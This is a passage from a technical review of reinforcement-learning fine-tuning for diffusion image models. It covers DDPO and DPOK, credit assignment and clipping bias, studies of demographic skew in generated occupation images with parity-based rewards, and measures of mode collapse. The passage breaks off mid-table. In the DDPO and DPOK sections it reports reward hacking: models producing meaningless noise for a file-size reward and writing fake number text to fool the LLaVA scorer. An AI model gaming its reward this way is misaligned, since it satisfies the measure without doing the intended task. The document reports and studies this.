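$$\hat A=\frac{r(x_0,c)-m_c}{s_c}$$

Suppose pictures of a dog score 0.8 on average and pictures of a dolphin on a bicycle score 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A poor dog picture that scores 0.7 then has a normalized score of $-1$, and an excellent dolphin picture that scores 0.5 has $+2$. With raw scores, the poor dog picture would have had more influence.

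Per-prompt averages are only practical when each prompt comes up often. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained on more than a million prompts and used the mean and variance of each batch instead. Because a batch mixes easy and hard prompts, the weight an image gets then depends partly on how easy its prompt is.

### One round of training

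In Black and colleagues' main experiments, a round of DDPO went as follows:

1. Draw prompts from the list and generate 256 images with 50 denoising steps each. Store every noisy image and the probability of every step.
2. Score the 256 finished images.
3. Normalise each score with the running mean and standard deviation for its prompt.
4. Split the images into four batches of 64. For each batch, compute the probabilities of the stored steps under the current weights, form the ratios, add up the clipped gradients over all 50 steps and update the weights.
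5. Discard the images and start again with the updated model.

Each round of training uses 12,800 denoising steps but only 256 scores. A simpler variant makes one update per round, so it needs no importance-sampling ratios.

The policy gradient needs far less memory than backpropagation through the whole trajectory, since it can process one step at a time. It also works with any reward, but its estimates are noisier. Tighkhorshid and colleagues note that the two approaches estimate the same gradient on average if the sampler adds the same noise.

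When Black and colleagues trained only the network's ordinary prediction but still sampled with guidance, performance deteriorated soon after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance strength badly calibrated, and fixed the problem by treating the guided prediction as the policy in both training and sampling. Tighkhorshid and colleagues add a mathematical reason for doing so. If guided sampling produces the images but the new probabilities come from the unguided network, the ratio $\rho_t$ differs from 1 before training starts.

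### DPOK's penalty for moving away

DPOK uses the same decision process and the same policy gradient, and adds a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Ideally, the penalty would compare the tuned and base models' distributions of finished images. These have no usable formula, so Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at the individual steps:

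$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

For two Gaussians with the same spread, each term on the right is simply

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

the squared distance between the two centres in units of the noise. The training objective is $\alpha$ times the average reward minus $\beta$ times this sum, with $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=0.01$ in the single-prompt experiments.

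The bound is stricter than the quantity it replaces, because it penalizes differences in the route two models take even when they produce the same images. It also penalizes the same shift of the centre more at a late step, where $\sigma_t$ is small, than at an early one.

Fan and colleagues also simplified the penalty's gradient. An early step affects the penalty directly, through its own distance from the base model, and indirectly, by changing the noisy images that later steps receive, and so how far those steps are from the base model. The exact gradient includes both effects, but they dropped the indirect one to save computation and found that the rest worked well enough in practice.

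### What DDPO learned to draw

Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose four tasks, most of them hard to specify in a prompt:

| Task | Reward | Prompts | Change in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | Small JPEG file | 398 animals | Backgrounds vanished and subjects became smooth |
| Incompressibility | Large JPEG file | 398 animals | Sharp edges and high-frequency noise |
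| Beauty | A network trained on 176,000 human ratings | 45 animals | Photographs turned into artistic drawings |
| Match to the prompt | Similarity between the prompt and an automatic description | 45 animals, each with 3 activities | Pictures fitted the prompt better and looked more like cartoons |

For the last task, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and a text-comparison score measured how much of the prompt the description covered. The activities in the prompts were riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

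On the first three tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images. DDPO did slightly better with several updates per round than with one. Part of its advantage might have come from fresher samples, because it drew 256 images per round and reward-weighted training drew 10,000. Black and colleagues checked this by making the reward-weighted method sample more often. This improved its results up to a point and then worsened them, and the method never matched DDPO at any setting. The result supports their view that using exact step probabilities matters.

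They also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which steers each image towards a higher beauty score during generation without changing the model's weights. For the prompt "wolf", the base model averaged 5.95, universal guidance 6.14 and DDPO 6.63. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per image on their hardware, compared with four seconds for the tuned model.

Training on many prompts at once helped with the hardest ones. The base model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it almost nothing to learn from. Its results on that prompt improved because it also learned from easier prompts. The changes carried over to animals and household objects outside the training list, and to a new activity, taking an exam. This carry-over was measured only on the beauty task, where the gain was smaller for objects than for new animals.

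The cartoon style was a side effect of the training. Black and colleagues suggest that it appeared because web images of animals doing human things are more often illustrations than photographs, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is correct, training for a better match to the prompt also brought out a bias from the original data.

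Some runs ended in reward hacking. When rewarded for large files, the model eventually produced noise with no recognisable content. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, it exploited a weakness in LLaVA by writing text that resembled the number. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". As with plain reweighting, this happened without access to the gradient of the reward. DDPO had no built-in protection against it. For their sample images, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model before it deteriorated.

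### DPOK's experiments and "Four roses"

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using ImageReward as the reward. At first they trained a separate model for each of four short prompts, which asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park and a dog on the moon. They compared DPOK with a reward-weighted method, using 20,000 images and a KL penalty for each. The reward-weighted method trained on a fixed set of images from the base model, while DPOK trained on new images sampled from the model as it was updated.

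DPOK scored higher on ImageReward than the reward-weighted models on all four prompts and avoided much of their oversaturation. Eight people compared sets of four images, and on average they preferred DPOK's for both image quality and match to the prompt. The tuned models also did better on some related prompts they had not been trained on, such as "A green colored cat".

There is less evidence that the KL penalty helps. Fan and colleagues switched it off only for the green rabbit prompt, and the images then had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues later trained one DDPO model without the penalty on essentially the same four prompts and scored higher than DPOK's published results on all of them. But they also used a much higher learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The reward did not include the beauty score, which had begun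 to fall for the four wolves prompt within 25,000 scored images. This is a sign of reward hacking. The reward model, ImageReward, is also weak at counting. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it agreed with human labels in 86% of comparisons about colour and 74% of those about number.

Their best-known example concerns a bias from web data. "Four Roses" is a brand of whiskey, and the base model tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses". After training on this one prompt, the model drew flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The change in the pictures is better evidence of improvement than the higher score, because the training maximised that score.

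Fan and colleagues present the case as a way to reduce bias in the base model. It shows that a reward learned from people can override a strong association from the web, at least for one prompt. This kind of bias is easy to correct because every picture of a bottle is wrong by itself and gets a low score. By contrast, if a model draws mostly men for "a chief executive", each picture may fit the prompt, and a reward that scores one image at a time can't detect that the proportions are wrong. Fan and colleagues also warn that many people will reuse public reward models, so the biases of those models should be thoroughly documented.

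DPOK produced smaller gains on larger sets of prompts. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from a collection of everyday photographs, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Aesthetic scores hardly changed. These runs needed 50,000 images, more tuning and a weaker KL penalty.

### Which step earned the reward

In DDPO, all 50 steps of an image get the same weight. Working out which of them deserved it is the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the standard approach, which starts from the value of a state. For a diffusion model, this is the average final score if the model carries on from a given noisy image:

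$$V_t(x_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t,c\big],\qquad V_0(x_0)=r(x_0,c)$$

A good step raises the value and a bad one lowers it, so the advantage of a step is the change it makes:

$$A_t=V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-V_t(x_t)$$

When the advantages of a whole trajectory are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t=r(x_0,c)-V_T(x_T)$$

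The steps together account for the reward minus the value of the starting noise. Some starting noise leads to good pictures more often than other noise, and no step should get credit for that.

Suppose a model makes an image in three steps for the prompt "a cup to the left of a book". The starting noise has a value of 0.5. The first step puts a cup-like smudge on the left, and the value rises to 0.8. The second step bends the cup's rim, and the value drops to 0.7. The last step happens to repair the rim, and the picture scores 1.

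| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage of the step | Reward minus value of starting noise | Reward minus value before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the cup | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bends the rim | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Repairs the rim | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The advantages add up to 0.5, as they should. Uniform credit (fifth column) gives +0.5 to every step, including the harmful one.

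It is tempting to conclude that uniform credit teaches the wrong thing, and papers often blur this point. For example, *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) argues, about a later relative of DDPO, that giving every step the final reward assumes identical contributions and attributes them inaccurately. That is a fair description of a single image. It isn't true of the average over many images, which determines where the plain policy gradient leads:

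$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big]$$

The first equality averages over everything that can happen after the step. The second subtracts the baseline $V_t(x_t)$, which does not change the average.

The example shows why this works. When the second step bends the rim, the last step does not always repair it, and the final score averages 0.7. The average weight on bending the rim is therefore $0.7-0.5=+0.2$. Across all possible second steps from the same noisy image, the average weight is $0.8-0.5=+0.3$. Training pushes towards bending the rim, but it pushes harder towards the alternatives. Because probabilities must add up to one, the bent rim becomes less likely.

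Uniform credit is noisy because the weight on each step includes the luck of the starting noise and of all the other steps. These contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If 50 steps mattered equally and the starting noise not at all, only 2% of the variance in a step's weight would come from that step. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where the noise grows with the number of steps because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of past and future ones. Averaging over more images reduces the noise, but each image requires 50 runs of the network and a score.

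DDPO's per-prompt mean removes none of this luck within a prompt, but a learned estimate of $V_t(x_t)$ can remove some, as the last column of the table shows. Fan and colleagues tried this for "A dog on the moon", and the ImageReward score after training rose from 0.86 to 1.51, a large gain but on only one prompt. Vysotskyi and colleagues later used a similar estimate and measured steadier gradients than DDPO's. Subtracting the value before a step removes the luck of everything before it, but not of what follows. This helps the early steps least, because nearly the whole trajectory is still ahead of them.

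Using the step advantage, $V_{t-1}-V_t$, would also remove the noise from later steps. But it uses the value estimate in place of the true reward, so errors in the estimate bias the gradient. Subtracting a wrong estimate from the true reward doesn't change the average gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because no number of samples will remove it. Researchers have since tried various ways to estimate each step's contribution.

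### Where the real bias comes from

Uniform credit is unbiased in the plain policy gradient, but DDPO and DPOK add steps that introduce bias, such as reusing old samples. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the change in the probability of a single step, but not for the change in the probability of reaching the noisy image where that step began. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) shows that an objective of this kind ignores changes in which states the model visits, and that its gradient is exact only at the weights that produced the samples. Both Fan and colleagues and Vysotskyi and colleagues write the corrected formula as if it were exact. DDPO makes four updates per round and DPOK makes five, so all but the first in each round are approximate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) gives this approximation as the reason for keeping each update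 small.

Clipping adds a bias of its own, because it drops some terms from the average and keeps others. Which ones it drops depends partly on chance. If an update has moved the centre of a step by $d$, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\rho_t=\frac{\varepsilon_t^{\top}d}{\sigma_t}-\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The second term measures how far the policy has moved, and the first depends on the noise the sampler drew. With $\lVert d\rVert/\sigma_t=0.1$, the second term is $-0.005$, while the first varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is twenty times as large. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) points out that two trajectories can therefore get different clipping decisions even though the model has changed by the same amount.

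The second term is always negative, so the typical ratio lies below 1 and reaches the upper limit less often than it should. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found this shift in a DDPO-like method for flow models, and also found that the ratios varied more at late steps. Clipping therefore failed to limit some updates, mainly those that made high-scoring trajectories more likely. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) treats the same problems as established. Vysotskyi and colleagues did not see these problems in their diffusion model, where the ratios stayed close to 1 even before clipping. However, they pooled all the steps, which could hide a difference between early and late ones.

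Tighkhorshid and colleagues list several smaller distortions caused by their version of normalisation. The mean includes the score of the image it is subtracted from, so it isn't strictly independent of the actions. For a simple mean over $N$ independent images, this only multiplies the average gradient by $1-1/N$, which hardly matters. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when each prompt has its own. If the scores for one prompt vary by 0.01 and those for another by 0.1, a difference of a given size counts ten times as much for the first. Training then no longer maximises the plain average reward, and it can optimise for differences too small for anyone to notice. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also limit the normalised score to between −5 and 5, which weakens the influence of a rare outstanding image.

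These normalisation effects change how much an image or a prompt counts, but they scale every step of a trajectory by the same factor. Clipping acts on each step separately, so it can shift the balance between early and late steps, and generating more images with the same settings will not correct that.

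## 2023 to January 2024: bias learned from web data and the first rewards meant to correct it

Image models inherit social bias from web images, but it shows only in a large sample of a model's pictures. From late 2022, researchers generated such samples and counted who appeared in them. In 2023, researchers first tried to correct the proportions by fine-tuning the models.

### Counting who appears

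Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labour statistics. They labelled the faces using CLIP, the network that also encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of photographs of people for each self-reported race and gender, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was a woman.

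The skew reversed a difference in the US workforce, where a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white. Most of the generated cooks were non-white, while most of the generated chefs, whose real counterparts earn nearly twice as much as cooks, were white. The labels are crude, since the only options were white, Black and Asian, and CLIP may share some of the generator's associations because it is part of the generator.

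Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, published in 2023, avoided identity labels altogether. They generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and an algorithm sorted these into 24 groups of similar-looking pictures. Then they generated images for 146 professions with three systems and checked which group each one resembled most. A single group, which came mainly from prompts for white men, took in 40% of the profession images. The table gives the percentage that fell into groups associated with the word "woman":

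| Professions, ranked by women's share of the US workforce | Workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed women at close to their actual share of the workforce in professions dominated by men or by women, but showed too few women in mixed professions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 showed too few women in all of these professions. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Bianchi and colleagues, who saw a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features in DALL-E's pictures of occupations and credited OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI can change a hosted system at any time, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

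*DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023) measured distance from an even distribution, using 83 professions and nine images per prompt. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for one gender only, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.36, which corresponds to a split of about 86 to 14 in a typical profession. Some of that score is due to chance, since with only nine images, a model equally likely to draw a man or a woman would still score about 0.14.

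They measured skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale, after using software to estimate the lighting, because a face in shadow has darker pixels. Almost all the faces came out at tones 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale, whereas Bianchi and colleagues reported that the faces for some jobs were nearly all white. The studies all found little variety, and their disagreement about what dominates may partly reflect how it was measured, since race and skin tone are not the same thing and software may place faces it can't classify clearly near the middle of its scale.

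### Copying the data or exaggerating it

A gap between generated images and the workforce can arise in two places. Web images may misrepresent the workforce, and the model may misrepresent the web images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked at the second gap, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its public training data. For each of 62 occupations they computed

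$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated images and $T$ the percentage among the training images whose captions name the occupation. A positive $A$ means that the model is further from an even split than its data. The average was 12.6 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate the skew considerably.

Most of the apparent gap in gender bias between the training images and the generated ones came from comparing captions with prompts that were worded differently. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They did so in 68% of captions for female mechanics but only 30% of those for male mechanics. The test prompts never mention gender. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers but in only 10% of those whose captions left gender out, which matches the 10% of generated images that showed women.

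When Seshadri and colleagues dropped the captions that mentioned gender, the average fell to 8.7 points. When they also chose captions worded like the prompts, it fell to 4.4. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.7, but this figure is misleadingly low because many of those captions state the gender. For the captions that did not, the average was 2.1.

So the model mostly reproduced the bias in its data, as expected from a loss that rewards matching frequencies. Some exaggeration remained, mainly for two of the four prompts, and the averages leave out occupations where the data and the model were skewed in opposite directions. Because the right baseline is hard to find, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) uses none and measures only how the skew changes with the sampler's settings.

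A model that accurately reproduces web data can still misrepresent the world, and newer models have not reliably done better. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 77% of the images from version 1.5, 81% from SDXL and 70% from version 3 Medium. Even in the version 3 Medium images, women's share was on average 20 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. The proportion of white faces rose slightly, from 57% in version 1.5 to 62% in version 3 Medium.

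Tests of other recent generators have found different gender biases. According to *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), Flux-1 showed men in 98% of its images of high-income jobs and 79% of its images of low-income jobs. In *BAFIS* (2026), which used English and German prompts, FLUX.1-dev favoured women's faces in one language and was nearly balanced in the other. The models tested there were no more skewed by gender than the German workforce. Differences between the prompts may explain much of this. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work".

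Findings on skin color are more consistent. *BAFIS* found a significant preference for white skin in every model and both languages, and *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that light skin tones dominated in most of the 12 occupations.

### A score for a whole batch

A reward for single images was enough to correct the "Four roses" prompt, but to correct proportions the reward has to depend on several images at once. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the image-sharing company Pinterest, built such a reward in January 2024 from the statistical parity distance:

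$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{n_a}{n}-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $n_a$ the number that a classifier puts in class $a$, and $K$ the number of classes. The reward is $-D$. They used four classes of skin tone, from dark to light. If all the images fall into one class, $D=\sqrt{0.75^2+3\times0.25^2}\approx0.87$. If they split evenly between two classes, $D$ is 0.5, and if they split evenly among all four, it is 0.

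During training, they computed $D$ on 16 images from the same prompt. That is a small sample. A perfectly balanced model would produce exactly four images in each class only about once in 68 batches. For such a model,

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=\frac{1-1/K}{n}=\frac{0.75}{16}\approx0.047$$

so a typical batch scores about 0.2. Near balance, then, the differences in reward from one batch to the next are mostly luck.

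All 16 images in a batch receive the same reward, so training can learn which of them helped only by comparing batches. Suppose one batch has 13 light-skinned people and one person in each of the other three classes, which gives $D=0.65$, and another has ten light-skinned people and two in each other class, which gives $D=0.43$. If normalisation gives the first batch a weight of $-1$ and the second $+1$, training discourages 13 light-skinned images and encourages ten, a net push of $-3$. For the other tones it discourages three and encourages six, a net push of $+3$. The direction is right, but most of the individual pushes cancel out. Training also still faces the older problem of dividing an image's score among its 50 denoising steps.

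The rest of the method follows DDPO, with changes for scale. Zhang and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2 and alternated between three tasks:

- For human preference, they used 1.5 million prompts from real users, less 2,000 for testing, with ImageReward as the reward.
- For composition, they used over a million prompts that named two objects, such as "an apple next to an avocado". The reward was an object detector's average confidence that both were there.
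- For skin tone, they used captions that a network had written for 240 million Pinterest pictures of people, after removing those that mentioned race or ethnicity.

They normalised rewards over each batch, and in each round they updated the model on only five randomly chosen steps out of 50.

They also kept training on the ordinary denoising loss, using 12 million web images, to limit how far the model drifted. Without this loss, the pictures became grainy and less realistic. DPOK's KL penalty serves a similar purpose, but it compares the tuned model with the base model instead of using real images. The denoising loss has a drawback for fairness, because it moves skin tones back towards their frequencies in web images, which the parity reward is meant to correct.

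### Training on preference alone made the skew worse

In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's images to the base model's 80.3% of the time. The paper's abstract mentions this figure together with gains in composition and diversity, but the comparison comes from the human preference experiment, so the tuned model was probably trained on ImageReward alone.

That experiment also gives some evidence about reward hacking. On user prompts, ReFL reached an ImageReward score of 1.29, while the policy-gradient model rose from 0.17 to only 0.85. People still preferred the policy-gradient model, and ReFL's pictures were full of unnecessary detail and high-frequency noise.

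Training for skin-tone balance lowered $D$ from 0.556 to 0.453 on portraits of 100 occupations. If the three smaller classes were equal in size, the largest would have shrunk from about 73% of the images to 64%. This looks modest, though Zhang and colleagues call it a great reduction. RAFT, a simpler method that retrains the model on its own highest-scoring images, reached 0.464, but its images were oversaturated and less realistic.

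The most important result is in the comparison of models trained on one reward with a model trained on all three:

| Training | ImageReward (higher is better) | Object detection (higher is better) | Parity distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Composition only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
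| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone raised the parity distance from 0.567 to 0.659. By the same conversion, the largest skin-tone class would have grown from 74% of the images to 82%. Fine-tuning therefore increased the skew the model had learned from web data, even though the training prompts came from ordinary users and the reward was a general measure of what people like.

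The experiment does not show why. ImageReward may give higher scores to lighter skin, or any strong reward may make a model's images less varied, which would make the most common kind of face even more common. The composition reward hardly changed the parity distance, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, but that reward involved pictures of objects, not people.

Joint training reduced the distance to 0.499 and kept most of the gain in ImageReward. Zhang and colleagues say that the joint model keeps over 80% of each specialised model's performance, but it keeps 84% of the improvement over the base model for preference, 66% for composition and 77% for skin tone. Still, a single model improved on all three measures, which makes it hard to argue that images people prefer must be less diverse.

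### Aligning the distribution through gradients

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, had already tried to correct proportions with a gradient-based method like those of DRaFT and AlignProp. Their loss sets a separate goal for each image, chosen to meet the target proportions with the smallest total change. If a batch of 24 portraits has 20 men and four women, and the target is an even split, the method leaves the four women and the 12 most clearly male faces alone and sets "woman" as the goal for the other eight.

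The method draws many random batches of goals from the target distribution. It gives an image a goal only if the image would receive the same goal in at least 80% of the batches when training for gender or race alone, or at least 60% when training for both. A classifier measures how far each face is from its goal, and the gradient flows back through the classifier and the image to the model. Other loss terms keep each image close to what the base model would have made from the same noise and keep the faces realistic.

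Like the other groups of 2023, Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient through all the steps was useless. After 1,000 updates the loss had not fallen at all. The derivative of the finished image (strictly, of the compressed version $z_0$ that the model works on) has the form

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_t A_t B_t\,\frac{\partial\varepsilon_t}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise prediction at step $t$, $A_t$ is a fixed weight, and $B_t$ collects the effects of that step on all the later predictions. $B_t$ grows explosively towards the early steps. DRaFT deals with this by training only the last steps. Shen and colleagues kept all of the roughly 20 steps but set both $A_t$ and $B_t$ to 1. Their gradient ignores how an early change alters the input to later steps, so it is biased, but it trains the early steps directly. If perceived gender settles within a few early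 steps, as Li and Chen's portraits suggest, that is a sensible trade.

They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They measured the average gap between the shares of each pair of groups, so a gender gap of 0.67 means a split of about 83% to 17%.

| Training target | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Even gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
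| Even race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With 60 images per occupation, a balanced model would still show a gender gap of about 0.10 by chance, so these results are close to the best possible. Balancing gender did not improve racial balance, and balancing race slightly widened the gender gap. As in the Pinterest study, the model improved on what the loss measured, and the remedy was to include both goals in the loss.

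The improvement looks much larger than that of Zhang and colleagues. If the smaller groups were equal in size, the largest racial group's share would have fallen from about 88% to 43% when Shen and colleagues trained for racial balance. Setting a separate target for each image probably helps a good deal. But the two studies used different base models and classes, and Shen and colleagues tested with the same prompt template they had trained on. For freer prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the race gap of the model trained for both goals fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Their method also needs a differentiable classifier, which the policy gradient does not.

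### Disputed labels and targets

Both methods depend on software that assigns people to categories by appearance. Luccioni and colleagues object that generated people have no gender or ethnicity and that nobody can read a real person's identity from a face. Cho and colleagues chose skin tone over race because race is a social category with no fixed visual boundary. Fixed categories also leave people out. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing for non-binary people or people of mixed background. They also merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one class because their classifier could not separate them reliably, so a model could score as balanced without generating any Latino people.

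One reply is that a large skew remains even when some labels are wrong. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one author checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain a male share of 76%. This argument supports using a classifier in an audit, but it gives weaker support for using one as a training reward. Training changes the images until the classifier's output changes, and a misclassified image can earn the same reward as a real improvement.

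When Shen and colleagues tuned the network that draws the image, the classifier classified some faces as one gender while people saw the other. They recommend tuning the part that processes the prompt instead, and they tested their models with separately trained classifiers. With a skin-tone reward, the obvious shortcut would be to darken the lighting. Luccioni and colleagues' unlabelled groups avoid fixed categories, but they depend on how another network measures similarity, and it is not obvious what share of the images each group should have.

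That question arises for labelled classes too. Zhang and colleagues aim for equal shares of four skin tones, but those classes need not be equally common in any real population, and different classifier cut-offs would change which mixture counts as balanced. They also decided the question for their human raters, whose instructions said that portraits of police officers should show a balance of light and dark skin.

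Labour statistics are the usual alternative to an even split, and the choice of target can change whether a model appears to show too few women or too many. In Gupta and Brown's tests, women made up 12 to 20% of the pilots generated by the three older models, which is below an even split but above the 9% in the US workforce. The statistics also depend on how a job is defined. Women make up about 29% of US janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners, and the prompt "cleaner" could mean either. A target based on the workforce would also train the model to keep drawing almost all construction workers as men, which some people would call accurate and others a stereotype.

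Shen and colleagues make the target adjustable. They asked for 75% young and 25% old people in every occupation, along with an even balance of gender and race, and got 24.8% old on average. The base model's average was 20%, but it varied widely between jobs, and all its senators were old. Making the target adjustable leaves open who should choose it. For many occupations, though, the choice hardly matters at first, because an even split and the actual workforce figures both call for a large correction in the same direction. Women, for example, are 48% of US scientists but at most 18% of the generated ones.

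An explicit target also defines when training should stop. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested the easier remedy of asking for diversity in the prompt. With these prompts, DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers, and Grok-2 drew few or no white people in several occupations. A parity reward would have penalised both results.

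## 2024 to early 2025: early steps found to be decisive and hard to train

DDPO gives every denoising step the same credit, and DRaFT usually sends the reward's gradient through only the last few. Neither choice depends on where in the trajectory a reward changes the picture. Several groups studied this question in 2024, partly because tuned models kept losing variety. They agreed that the early steps strongly influence the result, but drew nearly opposite conclusions about how to train them.

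### Measuring lost variety

In mode collapse, different starting noise leads to nearly the same image. A reward model that scores one image at a time can't detect this, so researchers measure variety on a large sample. A common measure is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many distinct images a sample effectively contains. A similarity function compares every pair among $n$ images, and the results fill a table $K$ with ones on its diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1 and describe how evenly the images spread over independent directions. The score is

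$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score for $n$ images is 1 if they are all identical and $n$ if they are all completely dissimilar. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so they count as little more than one image.

An older measure, the Inception Score, uses a classifier:

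$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over the sample. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels differ between images. It therefore combines clarity with variety across labels, but does not measure variety within a label. A model that repeats one perfect dog and one perfect cat scores 2, the same as one that draws a thousand different dogs and cats.

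### Switching models partway through

Barceló and colleagues studied mode collapse in a small diffusion model that generates celebrity faces without a text prompt. In October 2024 they reported tuning it with DDPO on three of the original rewards: the beauty score, small JPEG files and large JPEG files. After training on the beauty score, the generated faces clustered around the base model's highest-scoring face.

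To find out which steps were responsible, they started sampling with the tuned model and switched to the base model after 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 of the 40 steps, with 15 trajectories for each reward. They compared clean-image estimates from the same starting noise. Most of the difference between the tuned and original images came from the early steps, and by the halfway point it mattered little which model finished the image. They concluded that almost all the learning happens in the early steps and attributed mode collapse to over-optimising them.

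The test supports the first half of this claim better than the second. An early change alters the input to every later step, so even a model that changed equally at all steps would show most of its effect early. Comparing the tuned model with one whose weights were randomly changed by the same amount would have helped to separate the two. The test also measures how much each image changed, not whether the images became more alike.

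### Training from a later starting point

Their remedy, Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning, starts training partway along the trajectory. It makes several noisy copies of a clean image by separately adding noise up to a chosen step, then has the model denoise each copy. DDPO updates the model on those denoising steps. The copies share much of their layout, so training mostly compares different ways of filling in the details.

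The fixed-window version takes its starting points from set ranges, such as steps 8–12, 18–22 and 28–32 out of 40. The dynamic version tries every starting step and picks the one where the reward rises most, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original image.

The table shows averages over 2,142 images, with CLIP as the similarity function for the Vendi score.

| Training reward | Measure | Base model | DDPO | Fixed windows | Dynamic window |
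|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Beauty score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
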